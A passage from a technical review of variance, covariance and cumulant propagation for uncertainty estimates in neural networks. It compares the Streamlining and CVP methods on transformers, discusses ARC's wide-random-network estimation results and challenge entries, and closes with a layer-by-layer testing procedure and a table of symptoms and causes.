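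Using full covariances only in the late layers has a similar limit when earlier weights or inputs are uncertain. The full-covariance calculation can track correlations that arise in the late layers, but it starts from the variances produced by the diagonal calculation in the earlier layers.

### The rules for a transformer

A transformer consists of repeated blocks, 12 in ViT-Base. Each block first applies attention, which mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A residual sum adds each part's output to its input, and a normalisation layer keeps the values at a steady scale.

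Two recent methods cover all of these parts. Wieczorek and colleagues call the older one Streamlining, after the title of its paper. It linearises wherever a layer isn't linear and rescales the variance once, at the output. Their own method, Calibrated Variance Propagation or CVP, changes two of the rules and adds scale factors inside the network. In the tests described below, both run with variances almost throughout:

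| Part | Streamlining | CVP | What both leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Variance formula for uncertain weights | Same | Correlations between inputs |
| Activation function | Tangent at the mean | Exact mean and variance for a Gaussian | Correlations between units |
| Residual sum | Adds the two variances | Same | Correlation between the two paths |
| Normalisation | Scale computed from the means | Expected scale | Correlations between features |
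| Attention | Fixed attention weights | Same | Uncertainty in those weights, correlations between tokens |

Transformers commonly use GELU. For a pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact rule gives an output mean of 0.282 and a variance of 0.346. Approximating GELU by its tangent at the input mean gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25.

Both methods treat the branch and the skip path of a residual sum as independent, although they share an input. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* itself calls this assumption potentially harmful. Suppose every branch returned a tenth of its input. Each sum would then multiply the variance by 1.21, but adding the two variances gives a factor of 1.01. After ViT-Base's 24 residual sums, with no normalisation in between, the true variance would be 97 times the original and the estimate 1.27 times. If every branch instead returned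 minus a tenth of its input, the true factor would be 0.006, but the estimate would still be 1.27. Kuang and Lin's exact residual formulas don't apply directly here, because a transformer's branch contains several layers.

**Normalisation.** LayerNorm, the usual choice, computes the average m and the variance s² of a token's own D features. It then outputs

γ(x − m)/√(s² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned for each feature and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The difficulty is that s² depends on x. Streamlining computes s² from the mean features alone. CVP replaces it with its expected value,

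E[s²] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)v̄,

where s²(μ) is the variance across the mean features and v̄ is the average propagated variance. With this number fixed, LayerNorm is a linear map. If γ and β are known, the output variance of feature i is

γᵢ² [(1 − 2/D)vᵢ + v̄/D] / (E[s²] + ε).

Suppose D is 768, the mean features have variance 1 across the token, and each feature has a propagated variance of 1. The expected s² is then about 2, so CVP divides by 1.41 and Streamlining by 1. With γ = 1, the output variance is 0.50 under CVP and 1.00 under Streamlining. If the features are independent, CVP is almost exactly right, because an average over 768 of them hardly varies.

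Wieczorek and colleagues checked the rule with 4,000 samples on synthetic data and 200 on the activations of trained transformers, and its estimates matched the samples much more closely than those from Streamlining's rule. They describe Streamlining's variances on the synthetic data as too small in the main text but too large in the appendix, and the formula supports the appendix. They drew each feature independently in both tests, so the results provide little evidence about correlated features.

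Because it ignores correlations, diagonal propagation can overestimate the variance in a transformer as well as underestimate it. If all the variance in the example came from one random shift shared by the 768 features, LayerNorm would subtract it, and the output would have no variance. CVP would still give a variance of 0.50, and would wrongly shrink the mean features by 29%.

In an attention layer, linear maps compute a query, a key and a value for every token. Softmax turns the products of queries and keys into attention weights that sum to 1, and each token's output is the average of all the values, using that token's weights. Both methods compute the attention weights from the means and then treat the weights as fixed. With weights aₜ and values vₜ, the output has mean Σ aₜE[vₜ] and variance Σ aₜ²Var(vₜ).

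This rule ignores uncertainty in the attention weights. Suppose a token attends equally, on average, to two others with known values of 1 and −1, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1. The output then has a variance of about 0.17, but the rule gives zero.

The variance formula also assumes that tokens are independent, even though they all pass through the same uncertain weights. For example, an error in a bias of the value map shifts all 196 values equally, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. Yet if a token attends equally to all 196 tokens, the formula divides the variance of this error by 196. A few low-rank columns wouldn't solve the problem, because representing 768 independent biases takes 768 columns.

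Errors in the value map itself can be handled more simply by averaging the tokens first and applying the value map afterwards. The output is the same, but each uncertain weight then enters the calculation only once. This takes more computation, because each of an attention layer's several heads has its own attention weights and would have to average full-length tokens. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* also assumes that the heads are independent, although they all receive the same input.

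A classifier's final softmax acts on only one vector of class scores. CVP draws random score vectors from the propagated Gaussian and averages the resulting probabilities, which takes almost no time because the network doesn't have to run again.

### One scale factor or many

The errors from the approximations above add up over dozens of layers, so both methods use held-out data to correct the variances. Streamlining multiplies every output variance by the same number, chosen to minimise NLL.

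Multiplying every variance by the same factor can't change which predictions have the most variance. If one image has a propagated variance of 5 and another has 4, the first still has more after scaling. To reverse the order, a method has to change how much different sources of variance contribute relative to each other. Suppose the first image gets 4 from the early layers and 1 from the late ones, and the second gets 1 and 3. Halving the early contribution gives totals of 3 and 3.5, so the second image now has more variance.

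CVP can make such changes because it puts scale factors before the activation functions and normalisation layers. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors jointly by minimising NLL, with all weights frozen. Since CVP's rules also let the variance affect the mean, the factors can change the predicted class. Streamlining keeps the propagated means identical to those of the mean network, the ordinary network with every weight set to its mean.

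Multiplying every variance by the same factor does not change a ranking by variance. However, a classifier usually ranks its answers by the probability of the chosen class, which also depends on the mean scores, so the factor can change the order. For example, suppose two binary predictions have score gaps of 2 and 1.5 and variances of 4 and 0.5. The classifier is more confident in the first when the factor is near zero, but with a factor of 1, averaging over the uncertainty gives about 78% for the first and 80% for the second. The benchmarks show at most small changes of this kind. With errors limited to 1%, Streamlining could answer 28.9% of CIFAR-10 images and the mean network 26.6%. The two methods had the same coverage on both models that answer questions about photographs.

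The last fitted factor, applied to the class scores, was above 100 in one model and below 0.1 in another. Factors this far from 1 mean the propagated variances were of little use before the correction, though the factors alone don't show why.

### Benchmark results

Wieczorek and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, four of which are in the table. They trained the models with IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for every weight in about the same time as ordinary training. In NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and in VQAv2 it answers questions about a photograph. BEiT-3 and ViLT are transformers that take images and text. Temperature scaling is a baseline that divides the mean network's scores by one fitted number.

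Times are relative to one Monte Carlo run, and the last column is the share of inputs the model can answer with an error rate of at most 1%.

| Benchmark | Method | Time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 1.34% | 23.5% |
| | Four runs | 4.0 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 1.60% | 23.0% |
| | Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 1.43% | 23.3% |
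| | CVP | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 1.40% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | Temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.47 | 2.80% | 51.9% |
| | Four runs | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 1.99% | 56.0% |
| | Streamlining | 2.3 | 87.2% | 0.48 | 3.01% | 51.3% |
| | CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 1.91% | 56.9% |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | Temperature scaling | 0.9 | 83.4% | 0.36 | 1.21% | 17.1% |
| | Four runs | 4.0 | 83.1% | 0.39 | 3.93% | 21.8% |
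| | Streamlining | 2.1 | 83.4% | 0.37 | 1.38% | 14.4% |
| | CVP | 2.5 | 83.8% | 0.36 | 1.27% | 23.5% |
| VQAv2, ViLT | Temperature scaling | 1.0 | 69.2% | 3.10 | 7.68% | 13.3% |
| | Four runs | 4.0 | 68.6% | 3.07 | 2.06% | 15.7% |
| | Streamlining | 2.0 | 69.2% | 3.10 | 7.70% | 13.3% |
| | CVP | 2.2 | 69.3% | 3.02 | 3.69% | 17.4% |

(VQAv2 uses a different loss, so its NLL column is comparable only within that benchmark.)

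CVP's clearest advantage is in deciding which questions to answer. With ViLT, it can answer 17.4% of them at the 1% limit, compared with 13.3% for Streamlining, and 10.8% at the 0.5% limit, compared with 2.6%. The benefit almost disappears on ImageNet, where the plain mean network reaches 23.7% without any propagation.

CVP often has a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than Monte Carlo sampling or temperature scaling. On VQAv2, four Monte Carlo runs had a much lower ECE than CVP, both with ViLT and with BEiT-3 (2.15% against 3.17%). On ImageNet, two Monte Carlo runs reached 1.18%, and temperature scaling also had a slightly lower ECE than CVP in a third of the time. On NLVR2, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CVP, but the difference was smaller than the standard error.

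The comparison with sampling somewhat favors CVP. The tables include no more than four sampling runs, and the sampling baseline had no correction fitted on held-out data, while CVP, Streamlining and temperature scaling all did. In the Streamlining experiments on ViT-Base, sampling kept improving up to about 50 runs. CVP is therefore a good use of the time two or three runs take, but these tables don't establish that it matches a Monte Carlo estimate from many runs. CVP also needs about twice the memory of an ordinary run.

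Streamlining's tests had a similar imbalance, since the paper describes a fitted scale factor only for its own method. On CIFAR-100 with uncertain attention weights, that method had an NLL of 0.426 and an ECE of 1.7% with a Laplace posterior, compared with 0.520 and 11.4% for 50 Monte Carlo runs.

Streamlining did worse with GPT-2, an early language model, on three tasks with two possible answers each. Sampling had the better NLL on two of the three, although the paper states that Streamlining systematically outperforms sampling there. On the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Streamlining had an accuracy of 50.0% and an NLL of 0.694, compared with 50% and 0.693 for a coin flip. Its ECE was still only 2.4%, because a model that is always about 50% confident and right half the time is well calibrated, even though its predictions are no better than guessing.

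### Which parts of CVP matter

Wieczorek and colleagues also removed one part of CVP at a time, replacing it with Streamlining's version or with nothing. These are averages over all six benchmarks:

| Version | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVP | 78.8% | 1.33 | 2.19% | 28.7% |
| Streamlining's normalisation rule | 78.6% | 1.35 | 2.06% | 26.0% |
| Tangents for activations | 78.6% | 1.37 | 3.52% | 28.2% |
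| One scale factor, at the output | 78.3% | 1.35 | 2.24% | 26.4% |
| No scale factors | 78.4% | 1.36 | 4.06% | 27.3% |
| Streamlining | 78.4% | 1.35 | 2.83% | 25.7% |
| Streamlining with factors inside the network | 78.4% | 1.35 | 2.87% | 26.8% |

The normalisation rule and the internal scale factors account for most of the gain in coverage. The exact activation formulas mainly improve calibration. Their half-point effect on coverage may be noise, because CVP's average here differs by the same amount from its average in the main comparison (29.2%). With CVP's rules, a single scale factor at the output gave lower coverage than no factor, even though it nearly halved the ECE. Calibration error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a correction when the model is meant to decline difficult questions.

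An earlier experiment in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* found the opposite for activations. Tangents had a better NLL than diagonal moment matching on all four small image datasets tested. On handwritten digits, moment matching was 94.9% accurate but had an ECE of 49.8%. Moment matching probably did worse because its exact formulas use the variance to shift the mean, so a badly wrong variance also makes the mean wrong. CVP can use its internal scale factors to correct the variance before each activation function, which a network without them can't do.

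### Full covariances in a transformer

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* partly compares full and diagonal covariances in a transformer, ViT-Base. One version keeps the covariances between the components of each token's value vector, and the other keeps only their variances. On five image datasets, the NLL differed by at most 0.01 and the ECE by at most 0.3 percentage points. Keeping the covariances took 14.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 4.4 for variances alone.

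This is weak evidence that correlations don't matter in transformers. Both versions treat the inputs to every attention layer as uncorrelated, so covariances from one block are lost before the next. Only the last two blocks had uncertain weights, and each version's predictions went through a fitted scale factor that can hide a wrong variance. Neither this paper nor the one by Wieczorek and colleagues carries full covariances through a whole transformer, though Wieczorek and colleagues suggest low-rank or block-structured matrices as a next step.

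The Streamlining experiments also include a less direct comparison, with a method that accounts for correlations between units. It uses the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the uncertain weights, which captures the correlations to first order without storing them. This took 17.2 milliseconds per image on ViT-Base. With a Laplace posterior on the attention weights, the Jacobian method had a worse NLL than Streamlining on all five image datasets. Only Streamlining had a fitted scale factor, so the image results may reflect that correction more than the treatment of correlations. Even without a scale factor, the Jacobian method with GPT-2 had a better NLL than Streamlining on two of the three language tasks, by 0.03 and 0.10 nats, and about the same on the third.

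## Errors that remain with the full covariance, and how to test for them

A method can compute every covariance in the loop exactly and still get the output wrong, because the loop treats each layer's pre-activations as Gaussian even though their distribution can be far from Gaussian.

### A constant output with a predicted spread

Kuang and Lin show the problem with a network that has one unit per layer, so there are no correlations within a layer to ignore. The input is a standard Gaussian. The hidden unit outputs 2 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit outputs α if the hidden value exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Since the hidden value is never above 2, the output is always 0.

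The hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. Moment matching replaces it with a Gaussian with the same moments, which exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. The predicted output therefore has mean 0.023α and standard deviation 0.15α. With α = 100, the prediction is 2.3 ± 15, but the true output is always 0, even though every moment before the last step was exact.

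The example is contrived, but no fast method can avoid all such failures. Kuang and Lin state that evaluating a network's output distribution exactly is NP-hard, and that moment matching is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Their statement about moment matching is loosely worded, because the layer-by-layer loop is fast and the hard problem is computing the true moments of a deep network.

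A network of Heaviside units can evaluate any logical formula on random coin flips, because the sign of a Gaussian input with mean zero is a fair coin flip and the units can compute "and", "or" and "not". The network's mean output is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so a fast, exact rule for the mean would also give a fast, exact count of those assignments.

A unit that switches on only if all of k independent inputs are positive does so with probability 1/2ᵏ. Heaviside units in the first layer output 1 for each positive input and 0 otherwise, and the next unit switches on if their sum exceeds k − ½. Moment matching treats that sum as Gaussian. With two inputs it gives a probability of 0.240 instead of 0.250, but with twenty it gives about 11 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The Gaussian approximation is usually good near the middle of a distribution and worst in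 its tails.

### Cumulants

The mean and covariance are the first two in a series of quantities that describe a distribution, called its cumulants. The third-order cumulant of three units is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a single unit it measures asymmetry, and dividing it by σ³ gives the skewness g. The fourth-order cumulant of a single unit is the average fourth power of its deviation minus 3σ⁴, and dividing it by σ⁴ gives the excess kurtosis h, which is positive if the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third order on are zero.

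Cumulants pass through a linear layer exactly. The rule for the third order has the same pattern as WΣWᵀ, with three copies of the weights:

κ(yₐ, y_b, y_c) = Σᵢⱼₖ Wₐᵢ W_bⱼ W_cₖ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ).

The cumulants of independent units add. In a sum of n such units, the third cumulant grows in proportion to n and the cube of the standard deviation grows as n^1.5, so the skewness falls as 1/√n, consistent with the central limit theorem. A ReLU unit whose pre-activation has mean zero has a skewness of 1.64, and the sum of 100 independent ones has a skewness of 0.16. Even with this small skewness, the sum exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 3.7 times as often as a Gaussian would.

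Skewness and kurtosis also change the mean after an activation function. For a ReLU unit whose pre-activation has standard deviation σ and mean mσ, the corrected mean is approximately

E[z] ≈ σ[ mΦ(m) + φ(m) − (g/6) mφ(m) + (h/24)(m² − 1)φ(m) ].

The first two terms give the usual Gaussian result. With m = 1 and a skewness of 0.5, the skewness term lowers the mean by about 2%.

Adding the third and fourth cumulants doesn't always help much. In Kuang and Lin's example, the hidden value has a symmetric distribution, so its third cumulant is zero and changes nothing. Its excess kurtosis is −2, and the corresponding correction lowers the predicted probability of exceeding 3 from 2.3% to 1.4%, but the true probability is zero.

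### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues (2026), at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extended covariance propagation to higher cumulants. Their networks have L hidden layers of n units and no biases, with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the mean of each output for a given set of weights. The score is the squared error, averaged over many random networks. ARC's wider aim is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something rare and dangerous, which ordinary testing could miss.

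The algorithm carries cumulants up to an order K that the user chooses. Linear layers follow the exact rule above. For an activation function, the algorithm expands it in Hermite polynomials around each unit's mean and variance, then uses a truncated sum to compute the output cumulants from the input cumulants. If the input cumulants beyond the covariance are zero, the untruncated formula for covariances reduces to the power series of Wright and colleagues.

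The covariance version keeps only the first term of that series for pairs of different units, but computes every variance exactly. Correlations between different units are weak in wide random networks, so the later terms shrink as the network widens. A unit's correlation with itself is always 1, so truncating the series for its variance would leave an error that doesn't shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of repeated units, along with a related correction for odd K, the algorithm's error stopped falling with width. They add that Kuang and Lin's exact covariances would hardly change the results in this setting. Their conclusion doesn't apply to networks with a few uncertain inputs, where correlations are strong at any width.

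The versions compare as follows:

| Version | What it carries | Mean squared error falls as | Operations (leading term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only (K = 1) | Means and one average variance | 1/n | 4n²L |
| Covariance (K = 2) | Means and the covariance matrix | 1/n² | 7n³L |
| Third order (K = 3) | Also third cumulants | 1/n³ | 30n³L² |
| Fourth order (K = 4) | Also fourth cumulants | 1/n⁴ | 24n⁴L² |

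One Monte Carlo run takes about 2n² operations per layer. At width 256, the mean-only version therefore takes about as many operations as two runs, and the covariance version takes about as many as 900 runs. The last two rows are for a version of the algorithm that stores the highest-order cumulants in factored form, which saves a factor of n.

Wu and colleagues proved the error rates for polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth, and their ReLU experiments matched these rates. For greater depths, they conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would then quadruple this limit for the covariance version, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

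At width 256, with the same number of operations, the factored algorithms had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling for the same accuracy, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

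These results concern only the estimated mean. Wu and colleagues didn't report errors in the output variances, and they couldn't measure calibration because they had no observed outcomes. The paper is good evidence that higher cumulants correct a real error in covariance propagation, but it doesn't show how much they would improve an error bar.

Higher cumulants matter more for rare events. In another test, the final units output 1 if their pre-activation exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output was the probability of exceeding 3. The third-order version used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities near one in 600,000, its relative error was below 30%, whereas that many runs would usually contain no such event. A Gaussian with the sampled mean and variance of the pre-activation did worse than the third-order version, mostly because it lacks the higher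 cumulants. A propagated Gaussian is therefore unreliable for probabilities this small, even if its variance is right.

All of this relies on random weights. ARC expects that specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian can matter much more in trained networks, and that an algorithm would need some guidance about which ones to track.

### What happens after 32 layers

ARC announced a public challenge to improve on these algorithms, writing that they break down as depth grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and Phase 2 used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. The findings below come from entrants' own reports.

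Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, measured a mean squared error of 0.000063 for covariance propagation over 40 of the Phase 1 networks. That is 39 times the error of Henry's sampling entry under the same limit on operations. But covariance propagation uses very little of that limit. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, got an error of 0.000059 using 0.8% of the limit, which is enough operations for about 520 Monte Carlo runs. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, includes an entrant's calibration that puts the variance of a typical output at about 0.04, so 520 runs would have an error of about 0.00008.

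Covariance propagation and plain sampling therefore perform about equally well at this depth for the same number of operations. Sampling wins the contest because it can use the other 99% of the budget for more runs, while extra time doesn't change the answer from covariance propagation.

The error is also small for most applications. A mean squared error of 0.000063 corresponds to a typical error of 0.008 in the mean, which is 4% of a typical output's standard deviation. Shifting a Gaussian prediction by that much adds less than 0.001 nats to its NLL.

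Henry traced the error by replacing parts of the calculation with their true values, taken from at least 100 million runs. Given the true mean and covariance of its input, the last layer had an error of only 0.0000012. The full calculation had an error about 52 times larger, so nearly all of it builds up over the layers. Henry then replaced one quantity at a time before every layer:

| Replaced with true values | Final mean squared error |
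|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000060 |
| Means | 0.0000016 |
| Variances | 0.00018 |
| Whole covariance matrix | 0.00010 |

Correcting the means removes almost all of the error, but correcting the covariances alone makes it worse, because errors in the covariances were partly cancelling errors in the means. The census also helps explain the drift. In these networks, a small error in a layer's means reaches the next layer at about the same size, so 32 small errors accumulate.

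This makes the calculation hard to repair one step at a time. Corrections based on the true cumulants greatly reduced the error of each step, but applying them throughout the calculation raised the final error from 0.000063 to 0.000088. Corrections that Henry fitted to the calculation's own accumulated errors lowered it to 0.0000074, though they needed 4,096 Monte Carlo runs per network. The census reports that simply multiplying the result by 0.992 cut the error about threefold, so much of the error is a systematic overestimate of about 0.8%.

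According to the census, some other corrections failed because the ReLU formula had a plus sign before the skewness term instead of a minus. With the right sign and the true cumulants, correcting only the last layer improved the estimate about tenfold.

Carrying cumulants beyond the covariance is no longer worthwhile at this depth and width. One entrant in the census measured that carrying third cumulants cut the error by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where the calculation was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory.

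In Phase 2, where the ratio of depth to width is eight times smaller, the ranking reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports an error of 0.0000039 for covariance propagation and 0.000000021 with third cumulants and an approximation to the fourth, about 190 times lower. Sampling was much less accurate. Correcting each unit's own skewness and kurtosis didn't help, because the useful information was in the third cumulants between different units. Cross terms therefore matter at third order as well as at second.

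Henry's measurements also show that random weights don't keep units nearly uncorrelated in deep networks, even with 256 independent inputs. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for the eigenvalues λ of a covariance matrix, is roughly the number of independent directions that share the variance. It fell from 128 in the first layer to 5.2 in the last. If all units in a layer had the same variance, their typical correlation would have grown from 0.06 to 0.43. By the rule given earlier for random weights, ignoring correlations of 0.43, as diagonal propagation does, typically makes the variance of a single output wrong by about 60%. A diagonal plus a few shared patterns should describe the covariance of such a layer well.

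### Several Gaussians instead of one

Another remedy is to carry a mixture, which is a set of Gaussians with probabilities pₖ, means μₖ and covariances Σₖ. Each one goes through the layers separately. The overall mean is μ = Σₖ pₖμₖ, and the overall covariance is

Σₖ pₖ [ Σₖ + (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ ].

The second term in the brackets is the spread between the components. In Kuang and Lin's example, the hidden value is a mixture of two points, 0 and 2, each with probability ½ and zero variance. Neither point exceeds 3, so the mixture gives the correct constant output.

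If every unit in a layer of 100 could be in one of two states, an exact mixture would need up to 2¹⁰⁰ components, so a practical method has to merge or discard most of them. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) used a pruned mixture to estimate the accuracy of small recurrent classifiers on a toy task, and then trained the classifiers to increase that estimate. Mixtures also suit an input with a few distinct possibilities, such as a sensor that is either working or stuck.

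A mixture has to match the way the distribution differs from a Gaussian. On the Phase 2 networks, 504aldo tried a mixture of Gaussians that differ only in scale. Its error was 0.0000023, which is somewhat lower than the error with a single Gaussian but about 100 times higher than the error with third and fourth cumulants.

### A test procedure

The errors described so far can partly cancel, and training or a fitted scale factor can hide them. A useful test therefore starts inside the network and leaves the data until last:

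1. Freeze the network and decide exactly what is random. Choose a few dozen inputs, including some unlike the training data.
2. Run the network M times for each input. Record the mean and variance of every unit and the correlations within each layer. If the weights are random, draw them once per run and keep them for the whole run.
3. Run the propagation method and compare it with these values, layer by layer.
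4. Repeat the propagation one layer at a time, starting each layer from the Monte Carlo mean and covariance of its input.
5. Repeat step 3 with all off-diagonal covariances set to zero after each layer, and change nothing else.
6. Only now measure coverage and NLL on held-out data.

The number of runs determines how small a difference the test can detect. For a Gaussian value, the sampling error of the variance is 14% with 100 runs and 4.5% with 1,000. Heavy tails increase it to about √((2 + h)/M), where M is the number of runs and h is the excess kurtosis. For a ReLU unit with a mean pre-activation of zero, h is 2.4, so the error with 100 runs is 21%. A thousand runs per input are enough to detect a variance that is wrong by 20%. Testing 30 inputs then takes 30,000 runs, which is practical for most networks because the test is done only once.

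Each difference between means should be divided by the reference standard deviation. A scaled difference of 0.04 is within sampling error for 1,000 runs and rarely matters anyway. Variance ratios are best averaged as logarithms. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests a slight excess, but the average of their logarithms is zero. The spread of the logarithms matters as much as their average, because it shows whether the error differs between inputs.

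Correlations need a different check, because an estimated correlation near zero has an error of about 1/√M, or 0.03 for 1,000 runs. The 1,000 units in the earlier example, with correlations of 0.01, would therefore look uncorrelated, even though those correlations multiplied the variance of their average by 11. The variances of the next layer's pre-activations are a more sensitive test, because each one sums thousands of covariances, weighted by the network's own weights. If a layer is too wide to store its correlations, the test can use these variances alone.

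Step 4 is Henry's test of a single layer. If a layer's result is wrong even when it starts from the right moments, the fault is in that layer's formula or in the Gaussian assumption. Kuang and Lin's example would pass every check on the hidden layer and fail this test at the output. The skewness and kurtosis of the pre-activations help distinguish the two causes. They require no extra computation, and for 1,000 runs with Gaussian pre-activations their sampling errors are about 0.08 and 0.15. If every layer passes on its own but the full calculation fails, the errors are accumulating. Replacing only the means or only the covariances can then be misleading, as Henry's results show.

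Step 5 isolates the effect of correlations because the weights, variance formulas and assumed randomness all stay the same. If the variance ratio at the output is 0.98 with covariances and 0.30 without, dropping them causes nearly all of the error. If the ratio is 0.30 both times, the error has another cause. If the ratio is closer to 1 without covariances than with them, two errors are probably cancelling, and the good result may not hold for other inputs. Setting the covariances to zero after one layer at a time shows where they matter, which helps decide where to use memory to store them.

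Step 6 should compute the NLL with both the Monte Carlo moments and the propagated ones, using the same noise variance. The difference is how much the propagation method worsens the NLL. If the Monte Carlo version is badly calibrated too, better propagation won't help. Comparing the NLL case by case is more sensitive than comparing coverage. With 1,000 test cases, a coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 95% from 94%. Inputs unlike the training data should be scored separately.

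### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The variance is wrong without covariances and right with them | Dropped correlations between units | Full or low-rank covariances |
| One activation layer gives wrong covariances from the right inputs, mainly for strongly correlated units | A series with too few terms, or a misprinted formula | Exact formulas |
| The variance goes wrong at a residual sum | Missing covariance between the branch and the skip path | Add the cross terms |
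| The variance halves when the number of steps doubles, even with full covariances | Reused weights treated as independent of the state | Carry the state–weight cross-covariance |
| The predicted variance jumps when the input changes slightly | Linearisation near a corner of the ReLU | Moment matching |
| Each layer passes alone, but the means drift with depth | Accumulated non-Gaussian errors | Higher cumulants if the network is wide, otherwise sampling |
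| The moments are right, but rare events are too frequent or the output has two peaks | The output is not Gaussian | A mixture or sampling |
| The moments match Monte Carlo, but coverage is poor | Wrong weight posterior or noise model, or changed data | Change the model, not the propagation |
| Coverage is good, but the variance ratio is far from 1 | Compensation by training or a scale factor, or large observation noise | Test on unusual inputs |

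Changing the number of steps is a quick way to detect the error from reused weights, and it needs no reference runs.

### What rescaling can repair

Multiplying all propagated variances by one fitted number corrects an error that has the same ratio for every input and output. If the variance ratio is 0.3 everywhere, a factor of 3.3 corrects it, and the user can keep the faster method.

The ratio usually varies. If its logarithm is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, the best single factor still leaves an excess NLL of s²/4 nats, assuming Gaussian outcomes and correct means. When s = 0.2, most ratios lie within about 20% of their typical value, and the excess is 0.01 nats, which hardly matters. When s = 1, it is 0.25 nats. The layer-by-layer test therefore shows in advance whether rescaling is worth trying.

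Multiplying the covariance by a common factor can't restore a variance that the method set to zero, as linearisation does for a ReLU network whose units are all off at the mean. It also leaves the means, the correlations between outputs and the shape of the distribution unchanged. In Kuang and Lin's network, the true variance is zero, so the best factor would be zero, but the predicted mean would still be wrong.

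The factor is also reliable only under the conditions in which it was fitted. If reused weights make the computed variance too small by a factor proportional to the number of steps, a correction fitted at 10 steps still leaves the variance five times too small at 50. Changing the input noise, the network's depth or the kind of data can also make the factor wrong, so the user should repeat steps 2 and 3 after any such change.
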